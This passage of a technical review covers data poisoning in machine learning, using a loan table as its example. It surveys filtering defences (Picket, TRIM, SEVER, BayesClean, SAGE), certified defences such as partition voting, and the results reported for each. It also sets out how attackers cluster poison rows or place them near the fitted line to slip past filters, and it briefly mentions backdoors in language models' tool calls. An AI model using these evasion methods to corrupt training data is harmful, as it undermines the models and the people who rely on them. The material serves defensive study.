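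A simple way to build a list of models is to repeatedly fit a model to a few randomly chosen rows. If a quarter of the table is genuine and five genuine rows are enough to fit a model, a random set of five is entirely genuine about once in 1,024 attempts. After a few thousand attempts, the list very probably contains at least one model fitted only to genuine rows. Charikar and colleagues use this argument to show that trusted rows and lists are closely related. Their own method produces much shorter lists.

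A more accurate list has to be longer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that a list of size

exp(C · (log(1/α))² / ε²)

can contain an estimate within a distance ε of the true mean, where C is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the exponent, so a list of 100 answers would grow to 100 million. The computing time grows even faster.

*Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) also describes list learning for linear classifiers that use only a few attributes. The method assumes that one such classifier labels every genuine row correctly, and it returns a list with at least one classifier that is nearly as good. The lender must still choose one, because an automatic loan system needs a single decision. A list of four models could be useful to an investigator who can check their predictions.

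### Errors chosen without seeing the data

The third way to get a guarantee above one half is to limit what the attacker knows. Suppose the debt-collection agency reports how much money it recovered from each loan, and some of its figures are false. If it never sees the application forms, it can't match its errors to the borrowers' attributes. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, show that a linear model can then be accurate even when nearly all the labels are wrong.

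A model with one attribute shows why. Suppose y = b · x + e, where b is the weight the lender wants to find and e is the agency's error. Dividing by x gives

y/x = b + e/x.

If x is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the error e, then e/x is above zero as often as below it. The false values therefore fall evenly on both sides of b, and the median of y/x stays close to b. The genuine rows, where e is small, make the estimate precise because their values cluster around b. The researchers use this idea in a fast method for tables with several attributes.

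They also analyse a more common approach that penalises small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so that huge errors don't dominate. If a fraction α of the labels is nearly correct, the number of rows must be at least proportional to

d/α².

For 20 attributes and 10% correct labels, the number of rows needed is 2,000 times an unspecified constant. Halving the share of correct labels quadruples that number. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) also allows a majority of wrong labels, using a method that removes outliers.

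The results assume that the attribute values are well spread, so that a few rows don't determine the fitted model, and that the attacker can't change the attributes. They also concern numerical labels. With only two classes, a wrong label has only one possible value, so flipping 60% of labels at random produces a table that looks as if it follows the opposite rule with 40% of labels flipped. A wrong number can take many values, so false numbers don't form a convincing alternative rule unless the attacker coordinates them with the attributes. If the agency could read the application forms, it could make its false figures follow such a rule, and the lender would again need a majority of correct labels.

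## Defences that find and remove corrupted rows

A filtering defence scores every row by how suspicious it looks, deletes the rows with the worst scores and trains the model on the rest. The lender doesn't have to know who altered the table or why. But the score has to measure something that differs between poison rows and clean ones, and the lender has to decide how many rows to delete. Both are hard when the attacker expects a filter.

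### How Picket scores a row

Picket, the filter that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, handles tables that mix numbers, categories and short texts. It relies on the fact that a row's attributes partly predict one another. Someone who knows a borrower's occupation, loan amount and home ownership can make a fair guess at the income, and a wildly wrong guess suggests an error somewhere in the row. Picket makes these guesses with a neural network called PicketNet:

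1. Hide one attribute of a row and train the network to predict it from the others. Do this for each attribute in turn.
2. After 50 passes over the table, start recording the losses, and average them over the next 20 passes.
3. Divide each loss by the median loss for the same attribute, then add up the results for each row.
4. Delete the rows whose total is unusually high or unusually low.
5. Train the lender's model on the remaining rows.

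For a number, the loss is the squared error. For a category or a text, the network assigns probabilities to the true value and a few random alternatives, and the loss is higher when the true value gets less probability. Dividing each loss by its column's median puts the losses on one scale. In a table with 20 attributes, a row with the median loss in every column has a total of 20. If the row's income is false and the loss for it is 30 times the median, the total is 49.

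Typing errors and mixed-up units produce high totals because they make a row inconsistent, but Liu and colleagues found that deliberately poisoned rows tend to have unusually low totals. Attackers often place many poison rows in a few spots, which makes the rows effective and keeps any one of them from looking isolated. If 300 invented loans are nearly identical, the network trains on almost the same combination 300 times in every pass and learns it before it has learned the more varied clean rows. The difference between poisoned and clean rows shrinks as training continues and the network fits everything better, so early scores detected corruption better than scores from the end of training.

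The lender still has to choose the two thresholds in step 4. With a fairly clean sample, the lender can set them so that the filter deletes no more than, say, 5% of clean rows. If the lender has no such sample, Liu and colleagues suggest drawing a histogram of the totals and cutting off the thin tails and any abnormal peaks.

Picket can't detect an attack that only flips labels. Its scores come from PicketNet, which predicts the attributes but not the label, and the attack leaves every attribute unchanged. A lender could treat the label as one more column to predict, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

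### What Picket detects, and what it deletes by mistake

The tests used public datasets on wine, incomes, household surveys, restaurants, the Titanic's passengers, food and possible pulsars. In most of them, 20% of the rows were corrupt. For the results in the next table, each filter learned from half of the data and scored the other half. The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a filter ranks a random corrupted row as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison methods were Isolation Forest, a one-class SVM and RVAE, a neural network that also detects outliers.

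| Data | Rows | Numerical, categorical and text attributes | Corruption | Best rival | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 4,898 | 11, 0, 0 | Poison aimed at a neural network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 5, 9, 0 | Systematic errors | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Household survey | 8,993 | 0, 13, 0 | Systematic errors | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Restaurants | 12,007 | 0, 3, 7 | Systematic errors | 0.66 | 0.88 |
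| Titanic | 891 | 2, 5, 3 | Systematic errors | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Food | 3,000 | 3, 6, 5 | Real errors | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Picket's main strength is consistency. Isolation Forest found poison well in the wine data but poorly in the pulsar data, while the one-class SVM did the opposite. On the only table with real errors, where people had marked 30% of the rows as corrupt, every filter performed close to guessing. The researchers explain that these errors were slight and did little harm to the models trained on them.

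The effect on the final model matters more to a lender than the detection score. Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the rows in the wine and pulsar tables, used Picket with thresholds from the histogram, and measured accuracy on clean test rows:

| Data | Model | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, after Picket | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Logistic regression | 68.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
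| Wine | SVM | 68.4% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Wine | Neural network | 65.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Pulsars | Logistic regression | 88.1% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Pulsars | SVM | 88.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Pulsars | Neural network | 87.2% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Filtering recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. However, both tables contain only numbers, because the attack couldn't handle categories. Picket's results on tables that mix numbers and categories therefore concern accidental errors, and backdoors that use categories, such as CatBack, came five years later. The attacker in these tests didn't try to evade Picket. Since the filter looks for rows that are too easy to predict as well as too hard, an obvious response for an attacker would be to spread the poison rows out until their losses look ordinary.

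Filtering can also hurt groups that are rare in the table. In the household survey, Liu and colleagues found that Picket kept a smaller share of the clean rows for less common home languages than for the most common ones. The gap was 37 percentage points when the table contained random errors and 48 points with systematic errors. Isolation Forest had larger gaps, of 56 and 60 points. For most other attributes, Picket's gap was under five points. If a lender lost half of its clean rows for a small group, its model would predict less accurately for that group, and an attacker would need fewer false rows to outnumber the clean ones that remained.

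Liu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the rows are corrupt. This is best read as a description of when Picket makes sense, because they don't prove that it works whenever the assumption holds. The median in step 3 can withstand almost half of its inputs being false, but those inputs are losses from a network trained on the poison rows, and nothing limits how far those rows can distort the network.

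### TRIM keeps the rows that fit best

TRIM, from the 2018 work on regression by Jagielski and colleagues, looks at how well the lender's own model fits each row. Suppose the table has N rows and the lender believes that p of them are poison. TRIM looks for the N − p rows that one model can fit most closely, which means it tries to

minimise Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², summed over the rows i in I,

over all parameters θ and all sets I of N − p rows. (The full version also includes the usual penalty on large parameters.) There are far too many sets to try, so TRIM alternates between two easier tasks. It fits a model to the rows it has kept so far, then sorts the whole table by prediction error and keeps the N − p rows with the smallest errors. It stops when the selection no longer changes.

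Neither task can increase the total error of the kept rows, so the process always converges. It may converge on a poor selection, though, because the first model was trained on data that included the poisoned rows.

In the original tests, TRIM brought the mean squared error to within 1% of the error without poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues found that it could reduce the error by a factor of 75 compared with RANSAC, an older method that fits models to small random samples, and by a factor of 1,295 compared with Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight. They designed their attacks to do as much damage as possible, and very damaging rows often lie far from the line that fits the clean data.

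### SEVER looks at gradients instead

SEVER, which Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes rows based on how they influence the fitted parameters. It trains a model, computes the gradient of the loss for each row and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then deletes the rows whose gradients deviate most in that direction, refits the model and repeats. Koh and colleagues describe it as a more sophisticated version of filtering by loss.

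The earlier one-attribute example shows how the two methods differ. It had 100 clean rows with x = 1 or −1 and y = x, so the correct slope is 1. With a range check at 2, the attacker adds rows at x = 2 and y = −2. At a fitted slope w, a clean row has an error of 1 − w and a poison row has an error of 2(1 + w). TRIM deletes the poison rows as long as their error is larger, which requires w to be above −1/3. Ignoring signs, the gradient is 1 − w for a clean row and 4(1 + w) for a poison row.

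Each defence starts from a model fitted to all the rows, then deletes the correct number of them. The next table shows the resulting slope.

| Poison rows | Corrupted fraction | No defence | TRIM | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 28.6% | −0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 | 33.8% | −0.34 | −0.61 | 1 |
| 75 | 42.9% | −0.50 | −0.85 | 1 |

With 51 poison rows, the first line lies closer to the poison than to the clean rows. TRIM therefore deletes 51 clean rows, and the slope ends up further from the truth than it would be with no defence. The clean rows can still be identified from the table, because those 100 rows fit a line perfectly and no other set of 100 does, but TRIM misses them because it starts its search from a poisoned model.

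The gradient filter succeeds in every line because the gradients of all the rows add up to zero at the fitted slope, so the smaller group must have the larger gradient per row. In this table, the poison rows have larger gradients until they outnumber the clean ones. But in real tables, clean rows with very high incomes also have large gradients, and the filter may delete those before it reaches the poison.

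### When the lender guesses the number of poison rows wrong

Both methods require the defender to specify how many rows to delete. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the defender doesn't know the number in an actual attack, and they note that a wrong estimate can harm the model whether or not the table is poisoned.

If the estimate is too low, some poison rows remain. In the example with 25 poison rows, TRIM finds the correct slope when it deletes 25 rows. If the lender expects only 10, TRIM deletes 10 of the poison rows and the other 15 keep the slope at 0.25.

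If the estimate is too high, the filter deletes clean rows too. TRIM deletes the ones the model predicts worst, such as low-income borrowers who got a low interest rate. This does no harm in the artificial example, where all the clean rows lie exactly on the line. In a real table, it removes borrowers who don't follow the general pattern, and the new model will fit the remaining rows so well that the lender may become too confident in it.

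Proda, a filter from 2021, is designed to avoid starting from a poisoned model. It fits a model to each of many small random groups of rows, refits each model to the rows it predicts best, and keeps the refitted model with the lowest error. With groups of five rows and 24% poison, about a quarter of the groups contain only clean rows. With 45% poison, only one in 20 does, so Proda needs many more groups. It also needs an estimate of the corrupted fraction.

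### Attacks that pass through several filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters against attackers who prepare for them. Each filter measures how unusual a row is. Two measure its distance from the average row of the same class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class averages. A third measures the distance to nearby rows, and a fourth measures how far a row departs from the main patterns in the table. The last uses the loss, much like a single round of TRIM.

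Each filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class, and only 2.9% of the final table was poison, so in principle the filters could have deleted all of it. The models were linear SVMs whose attributes were the word counts of each text.

| Data | Clean training rows | Attributes | Error without attack | Error after attack and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
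| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |

The same filters stopped every older attack the researchers tried. The new attacks instead concentrate the poison in a few places, so that each row has close neighbours and the model is more likely to fit the whole cluster. They also search for the most damaging rows within the filters' limits. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct rows, one for each class and repeated as often as necessary, can have the same effect on a two-class linear SVM or logistic regression as any larger set of distinct rows. This holds if the filter's limits stay fixed and the region they allow is convex.

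Both changes were necessary. When the researchers stopped concentrating the poison in one attack, some filters held the error on the Enron data to 11%. Another attack stayed concentrated but no longer ensured that the model would fit the poison well, and the loss filter held the error to 10%.

Any filter that deletes badly fitted rows can miss poisoned ones, because the attacker can first choose a harmful model and then build rows that fit it. If the attack works, the poisoned rows have a low loss under the lender's trained model, and some clean rows have a high loss.

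The strongest attack raised the error on the Enron emails to 19% even when the attacker didn't know the test rows. The loss filter worked much better when the lender used a loss function the attacker hadn't expected, so keeping the exact model secret may have some value.

The error rates probably overstate the danger to a loan table. Both collections have more attributes than rows, which favours the attacker, as in the early SVM attack on handwritten digits. The same attacks did less damage on two image collections. Koh and colleagues don't know exactly why, but one of their guesses is the number of attributes.

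### Trading damage for stealth

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published a regression attack with a dial between damage and stealth. It solves the usual two-level problem, but the attacker now tries to

maximise α · damage − (1 − α) · risk.

Damage is the model's error on clean rows, and the researchers rescale the damage and stealth terms so that neither dominates the other. The attacker cares only about damage at α = 1 and mostly about stealth at α = 0.1.

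The risk depends on the distance between a poison row and the line that fits the clean data. If σ is the typical error of a clean row and r is the error of a single poison row, the risk is proportional to

(r² − σ²)².

This is zero when r equals σ or −σ. The stealthiest poison row therefore has about the same size of error as an ordinary clean row, so it is hard to single out by its error. It also does less damage, so the attacker needs more such rows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this trade-off is often worthwhile for the attacker. Their example is a network of identical sensors, where someone who can break into one can break into many others with little extra effort. An employee with write access to a loan table can also add more rows easily, but an outsider may have to take out a real loan for each one.

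The attacker knew the training data and the type of model, but not the defence. The tests replaced between 0% and 45% of the training rows in four tables:

| Data | Training rows | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| LendingClub interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of household appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

The researchers judged each defence by how much it reduced the model's error, as a percentage of the error without any defence. A negative figure means the lender would have done better to train on the poisoned table without the defence.

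For most defences, the figure was negative when the attack was at its stealthiest. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the table was poisoned, and did harm above that level. Huber regression did badly on every table except the one on appliances. The defences did even worse with a small neural network than with a linear model.

In the experiments, the older defences were set to reject 40% of the rows, whatever the real share of poison was, which made them look worse than they might in practice. With 10% poison, a filter that deletes 40% of the table has to remove at least a third of the clean rows. The stealthiest attacks also do little damage, so deleting good rows can hurt more than removing the poison helps. Some of the negative figures therefore reflect a bad estimate of the corrupted fraction.

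That can't explain everything, because TRIM also failed when it was given the exact number of poison rows. In a synthetic example where the clean rows followed the line y = 0.8x with random errors, TRIM began to keep poison rows and delete clean ones once about 24% of the rows were poison. The researchers believe the poison had by then pulled the line so far that clean rows fit it as badly as poison rows did. The same thing happens in the example with 51 poison rows above, at a higher fraction that is still well below half of the table.

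### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need an estimate of the corrupted fraction. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range for each prediction as well as a single value. For a row with attributes x, the prediction has a mean μ and a variance

s² = 1/β + xᵀΣx.

The first term is the model's estimate of the random error in the labels, and the second is the uncertainty in its weights, described by the matrix Σ. The model learns β from the table. If the poison rows follow a different pattern from the clean ones, no line fits both, so the estimated random error grows and the ranges widen.

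BayesClean keeps the rows that lie close to their predicted values, measured in units of s. It flags rows at a middling distance for inspection and rejects those further away. (The published formula compares |y| with |μ + c · s|, where c is a constant, and would reject some rows that the model predicts perfectly. The description in the text implies that it should compare |y − μ| with c · s.)

In the synthetic example, BayesClean still removed the poison at a poisoning level of 30%, where TRIM failed. On the four real tables, it was about as good as the older filters at low poisoning levels and better than most of them above 20% to 30%. Its benefit was also steadier, and sometimes grew as the attacker added more rows. The same filter helped protect neural networks, although some results were worse than with no defence.

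BayesClean also relies on an implicit estimate, because a lender has to choose its limits for rejecting rows. In the experiments, the inner limit was 0.5 · s, and every row beyond it was rejected, including those that a person was meant to inspect. If the prediction errors in a clean table follow a normal distribution, a lender using these settings would delete about 62% of the table's rows, more than the 40% that the rival filters deleted. The limits were the same for all tables and corrupted fractions, so they were not tuned to each attack.

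BayesClean's limits also happen to suit this attack. The attack's stealthiest rows lie about one typical error away from the clean line, while BayesClean accepts only rows within half of its own estimate of the spread. That estimate grows with the amount of poison, so the two distances aren't directly comparable. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could place rows closer to the line, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't test an attack designed for it or prove a limit on the damage.

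### Starting from trusted rows

All the filters so far have to infer what normal rows look like from a table that may contain many poisoned ones. A lender with a set of trusted rows can compare the other rows against them. One of the oldest methods, RONI (2008), tests each untrusted row by training one model on the trusted rows alone and another on the trusted rows plus that row. It rejects the row if the two models differ too much. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM's error was up to 71 times smaller than RONI's. Checking rows one at a time probably works badly when each poisoned row does little harm alone but together they do a lot.

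DUTI, from 2018, looks for the rows in the untrusted table that contribute most to the model's errors on a set of trusted rows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared it with other defences, giving it trusted rows equal to about 3% of each training set. It was one of the better defences, even against stealthy attacks, except on the Boston house prices. It may have failed there because 3% of that small table came to only eight trusted rows for 13 attributes.

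Koh and colleagues raise two objections to relying on trusted rows. A lender who can verify many rows could train on those alone. And if the attacker gets poison into the trusted set, the defence will protect it.

*SAGE*, a paper from October 2026, gathers evidence from work on images about how large and how pure a defence's trusted set must be. Some defences assume 100 verified clean examples and others 1,000. One, De-Pois, uses a fifth of the training set, or 10,000 images in a common benchmark, and its detection score falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 when the share drops to 0.5%. The trusted set must also be nearly pure. Five defences that rely on one collapsed when less than 1% of it was poison, and for one of them a single bad image among 100 was enough. Purity is hard to guarantee by eye, as 48 professional annotators in one study missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels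 were correct.

### Learning from a few confirmed poison rows

SAGE's main idea is that the defender should also use the poison found during verification. Its standard set has only 22 examples, made up of two clean images from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. This is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images instead. A neural network, trained beforehand on a different image collection, turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The score of an unverified image is then

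Σ gⱼ · exp(τ · sⱼ) / Σ exp(τ · sⱼ),

where both sums run over the verified examples, sⱼ is the similarity to example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. For instance, with τ = 13, an image that has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean examples gets a score of 0.83. The two poisons outweigh the 20 clean examples because they are so much closer.

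The main tests used 50,000 training images, of which 500 were poisons with correct labels. Three targeted attacks, each run at three strengths, tried to change the prediction for one chosen image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every case and deleted 1.5% to 2% of the training set. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Attack success rates were similar in most cases with EPIC, a filter that uses no verified examples, but it deleted 18% to 40% of the images. SAGE still reduced the model's accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

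SAGE was less effective against backdoors, lowering the success rates of four attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. On a second collection with 200 classes, it found only half of the poisons, though this was enough to lower the success rate of one targeted attack from 30% to 10%.

When the researchers drew the clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE deleted seven to twelve times as many clean images and needed about five confirmed poisons to do as well as it had with the balanced sample. If a class has no verified example, its images can be closer to a poison than to any verified clean example. For a lender, this suggests spreading document checks across different kinds of borrower instead of picking files at random.

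The figure of 22 examples understates the work. If 1% of the training set is poison, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 random images to find two poisons. An inspector who missed 86% of poisons, as the annotators did, would have to examine about 1,400. Checking a loan against a payslip may be more reliable than judging an image by eye, but it also takes longer.

SAGE also assumes that the poisons resemble one another. The researchers expect that an attacker could weaken it by varying the poisons, but that this would also weaken the attack somewhat. They haven't tested this, or what happens when a poison gets into the clean examples. They tested SAGE only on images. The network could learn a general measure of similarity from one image collection and apply it to another, but two lenders' tables may have different columns, and the same column may mean different things. To use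 SAGE on loans, a lender would first need a measure of similarity that puts poison rows close together. Finding that measure is most of the difficulty in detecting rows that an attacker has designed to look ordinary.

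## Defences that prove how many corrupted rows they withstand

Tests of a filter cover only the attacks that researchers tried on it, whereas a certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same under any corruption of a stated kind and size. For example, it might guarantee that the lender's model would still refuse an applicant if an attacker had added any nine or fewer of the training rows, whatever those rows contain.

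The lender computes the certificate from the table it has, which may already be poisoned. If no more than nine rows are corrupted, the proof covers the unknown clean table, so the model makes the same prediction as it would have if trained on clean data. That prediction can still be wrong, because models trained on clean data make mistakes too. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test rows whose predictions are both correct and certified.

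The guarantees for malicious and nasty noise limit a model's average error over a population. A certificate, by contrast, applies to one applicant and does not require the clean rows to be typical. Retraining the model on every table that could be the clean one would provide a certificate, but this is infeasible because 10,000 loans with up to ten false rows allow about 2.7 × 10³³ such tables.

### Exact answers for small linear models

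In February 2026, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoided this enumeration by writing the attacker's changes, every step of training and the final predictions as a single optimisation problem. A solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the bound, the worst case is known exactly. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate, though it may be too pessimistic.

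The experiments used linear models. On an artificial table of 100 rows and two classes, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels (5% of the table), but not for six or more. On a real table of 320 diabetes patients, it found the best way to stop training from converging by altering 50 numerical labels (16% of the rows). Earlier approximate methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in these tests, which the paper attributes to the small size of the tables.

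Each certificate holds for one set of starting parameters and one order of the rows. A lender who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate.

### Nearest neighbours

Simpler models allow faster proofs on larger tables. A nearest-neighbour model predicts the most common label among the K rows most similar to the new row. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) explain in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that a false row can affect the prediction by being one of the K neighbours or by changing K itself, because users normally pick the K that predicts their own table best.

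The method first tries a quick proof that assumes an attacker stronger than the real one. If even that attacker can't change the prediction, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the method narrows down which sets of rows could matter and removes them one set at a time, retraining after each removal. It stops when it has found a set that changes the prediction, ruled out all the candidates or run out of time. For a table of 135 iris flowers with up to two false rows, brute force took 51 minutes per prediction, while this method took five seconds and gave identical answers.

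| Data | Training rows | Attributes | False rows allowed | Certified | Shown to be changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 135 | 4 | 3 (2%) | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Phone motion sensors | 9,784 | 561 | 97 (1%) | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 18,999 | 16 | 190 (1%) | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 36 | 180 (0.3%) | 75.0% | 23.0% |

These percentages count stable predictions whether or not they are correct, so they aren't accuracies. The letters dataset probably did badly because it has 26 classes. Each class has only about 730 rows, so 190 rows are about a quarter of a class.

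### Decision trees

In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) present Antidote, a tool that trains a tree once on a compact description of all the possible clean tables. It keeps a range for each count and score instead of an exact value. Suppose an applicant ends up in a leaf with nine borrowers, seven of whom repaid. If up to two of the nine rows are false, the share who repaid among the genuine rows is between 5/7 and 7/7. The majority is "repaid" in every case, so Antidote certifies the prediction.

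False rows can also change which split scores best higher up the tree. Antidote then has to follow every split that could have scored best, which widens its ranges. To save work, it follows only the branch that this applicant would take at each split.

On images of ones and sevens, a tree with two levels was 97.6% accurate. Antidote certified 38 of 100 test predictions against 64 false rows among 13,007, or about 0.5%. Drews and colleagues also tested two medical tables about breast tumours. Trees with three levels were 81.9% accurate on the table with 664 training rows and 5 attributes, and 92.9% accurate on the one with 456 rows and 30 attributes. On each table, Antidote could certify at least one prediction with about 0.5% of the rows corrupted, which is only two or three rows.

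A leaf whose training rows are almost evenly split between classes can't be certified at all. On the iris data, a one-level tree had a leaf split evenly between two classes, so one false row could decide the prediction for every flower that reached it.

### Voting over groups of rows

The methods above analyse an ordinary model. The alternative is to design a model that makes the proof easy. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) do this with a vote:

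1. Apply a fixed formula, called a hash function, to the contents of each row. The result assigns the row to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let each model vote on the new applicant, and return the class with the most votes.

Every row belongs to exactly one group, so adding or deleting a row changes at most one vote. This guarantee requires that each row's group depend only on the row's contents. If the lender assigned rows to groups in rotation, one extra row at the top would move every later row to a different group. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model.

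Each changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up, so it narrows the lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives at least

⌊(a − b)/2⌋ changes if the winner wins ties, or ⌊(a − b − 1)/2⌋ if it loses them,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the lender uses 50 groups, and 35 models vote to approve an applicant while 15 vote to refuse. After nine changes the vote is still at least 26 to 24. A tenth could make it 25 to 25, so the certificate covers ten changes if ties go to approval and nine if they go to refusal.

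An overwritten row can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the hash may assign the new contents to a different group. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four overwritten rows. The same applies to flipped labels if the hash includes the label.

The vote weakens the attack that Alparslan used against single predictions. If an attacker adds five identical copies of an applicant's row with the wrong label, all five land in the same group and affect only one vote. The attacker could spread the copies across groups by changing the income by a dollar in each, but the certificate already allows for false rows in five different groups.

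Certificates of this kind also cover backdoors, because they prove that an application containing a trigger gets the same answer as it would from a clean model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this doesn't help if the trigger fools a clean model too, as CatBack's sometimes might.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses partition voting to certify which software tools a language model calls when 0.5% of its training data is poisoned. In practical backdoor tests, voting also cut attack success rates from 40–48% to below 6%.

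### More groups, weaker models

With k groups, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes. More groups raise this limit but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on images. In the table below, at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against the number of changes shown.

| Data | Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Share of training set |
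|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 0.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 0.01% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |

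For the digits, using 2.5 times as many groups raised the certified number by only 14%. For the signs and photographs, using more groups lowered accuracy and weakened the certificates, because the individual models' predictions differed too much to produce a large lead.

A loan model with 20 attributes probably needs fewer training rows than a model that recognises photographs. With 50 groups, each of the lender's models would still train on 200 loans, which might be enough for common kinds of borrower. But if only 150 borrowers share some unusual pattern, each group would contain about three of them.

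The vote tolerates corruption in nearly half of the groups, but these certificates stay far below half of the rows because the proof has to assume that one false row is enough to corrupt a group. With k groups of m rows each, k/2 changes are a share 1/(2m) of the table, which is 0.25% for groups of 200 and 2.5% for groups of 20. Reaching 50% would take groups of one row each, and a model trained on a single loan cannot predict repayment.

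*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by dividing the table into smaller pieces and using each piece in several models. Much larger improvements may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean rows, the number of poison rows a table of N rows can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If that is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few rows as possible.

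### Voting over groups of attributes

Row voting offers no protection if someone corrupts one attribute in every row, as a faulty credit bureau might. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) instead divides the columns among the models. Each model is trained on every row and label, but only on its own share of the attributes. Corrupting one attribute then changes at most one vote, however many rows are affected.

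Suppose the lender splits its 20 attributes among ten models, and they vote 8 to 2 to refuse an applicant. The prediction survives the corruption of any three attributes if refusal wins ties, or any two if it doesn't. An attribute corrupted in both the training table and the new application counts only once.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with boosted trees on two real tables, one for predicting temperatures and the other for predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa. A temperature prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a price prediction if it is within 15%. As before, at least half of the predictions were both correct and certified at the level shown.

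| Data | Attributes | Corrupted attributes withstood | Share of attributes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 0.8% | 85.3% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 0.3% | 84.6% |
| House prices | 352 | 3 | 0.9% | 65.5% |

These certificates hold even if every row is corrupt, but only if the corruption is confined to a few columns. For 35% of the weather predictions, the certificate covered seven corrupt columns, or about 21 million false cells in a table of more than three million rows. Accuracy also falls because no model can learn all the relationships between columns. If one model has the loan amount and another has income, neither can learn that a loan is large for the borrower's income.

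The guarantee also assumes that every label is correct. All the models train on the same labels, so in the worst case one flipped label could change every vote. Every model would also train on any added row. TabDoor's triggers use at most three attributes, so a certificate for three attributes would cover the clean-label version of the attack but not the version that changes labels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two ways to extend the defence to corrupted labels. The lender can divide both the rows and the columns among the models, which leaves each model with very little data. Alternatively, the lender can train each model on its own attributes for all the rows but on the labels of only one group of rows. Either way, a flipped label affects one vote and counts the same as a corrupted attribute. They prove that both methods work but leave open which gives larger certificates.

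### Earlier voting over attributes

Earlier defences also voted over subsets of attributes, but their guarantees covered only corruption in the row being classified. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) assume a clean training table and an attacker who alters a few attributes at prediction time. They trained 25 models on separate parts of a table that describes printed characters with 409 attributes. When the models voted on whether a character was italic, their error rate was about 6%, and it would be at most 10% on the same test rows if an attacker corrupted any five attributes (1.2% of them).

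Voting needs several attributes that carry much the same information, and a table with 20 carefully chosen columns may not have them. The experiment on a census table with 68 attributes used only three models because accuracy dropped quickly with more, and three models can withstand at most one corrupted attribute. On the forest data, with 54 attributes, voting beat an ordinary random forest when one or two attributes were corrupt. When more were corrupt, every method did worse than always guessing the most common class.

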